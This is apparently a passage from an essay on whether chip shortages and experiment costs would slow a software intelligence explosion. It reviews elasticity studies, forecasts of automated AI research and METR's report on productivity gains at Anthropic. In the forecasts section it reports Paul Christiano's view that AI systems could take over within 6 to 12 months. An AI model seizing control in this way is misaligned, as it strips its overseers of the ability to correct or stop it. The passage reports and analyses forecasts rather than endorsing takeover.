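*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. If a technique that works on a small model reliably works on a large one, a laboratory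 can test thousands of ideas using little compute for each. But if every test has to be nearly as large as the final training run, a shortage of chips will delay even excellent researchers.

Some evidence suggests that improving algorithms requires large tests. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and others, which found that training algorithms had improved by 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would help only if the training run grew with them. A laboratory that automated all its research but bought no more chips would, in that case, improve its models for a while and then stop.

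Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the case for a fast take-off. It argues that AI may not need better chips, because better software could make it dramatically more capable on existing ones. This addresses sceptics' common question of whether AI could build better chips quickly enough, given how slow chip factories are. It only partly answers the point about experiments, which also need chips, although more efficient software lets the same chips run more of them.

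The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* also quotes, compares AI research with mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and this year, he says, one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He expects models working with the same persistence to find a great many easy improvements in AI. But a program can check a proof without training a model, while most ideas in AI research need a training run to test them. Patel's comparison is strongest for the parts of AI research that can be checked more like proofs, such as making code faster.

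In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) describe experts as disagreeing wildly about how fast self-improvement could go. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing to see which holds them back. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would go with twice the researchers, twice the chips or both. Either method would provide more useful evidence than another decade of company accounts.

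A shortage of chips may also limit how widely a laboratory can use what it invents. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing as human-level AI, and the supply grows by about 28% a year. Without spare capacity at the start, the supply would take 18 years to meet that need. That growth rate looks far too low today. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, which would close the gap in under four years if it lasted.

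### Forecasts before and after METR's report

In 2023, Tom Davidson, now at the research group Forethought, estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His median was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years, according to a summary in *The AI explosion might never happen*. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reported in September 2025 that research based on interviews with AI researchers had put the possible speed-up at 2 to 20 times. Davidson's scenarios included a thousandfold increase in capabilities within a year.

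Others were more cautious. In an August 2025 study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8%.

METR's November report led several people to shorten their forecasts. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes an update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and new predictions from Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher. Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and has called for a pause. thezvi thinks there is a somewhat under 50% chance that an AI able to automate all AI research arrives in 2027, and warns that some people are overreacting. In an earlier post, thezvi noted that a naive extrapolation from METR's data puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year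 away.

Extrapolating the curve assumes that R is above 1, which METR did not measure. Anthropic was adding chips and staff throughout the period, so a doubled pace alone does not meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition. Dean Ball's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that some sceptics, including people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, objected to the lack of evidence in the redacted report, or pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing had grown even faster than its models' abilities. METR's finding about training compute answers only part of the spending objection, because a company can also spend more on experiments and running research agents.

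The 9% figure and Naam's factor of 5 to 10 both date from September, so neither reflects METR's findings. One of those findings, from staff polls at Anthropic, is that the reported productivity gain doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. In the economists' calculation, a doubling would meet the 15% threshold if the two models were less than about 4.5 points apart on the index. The polls are too weak to establish whether the threshold has been met, but comparing successive models is the right kind of measurement because the threshold depends on what the latest point of ability adds. An average that goes back to early 2025 could miss the moment when the loop begins to sustain itself.
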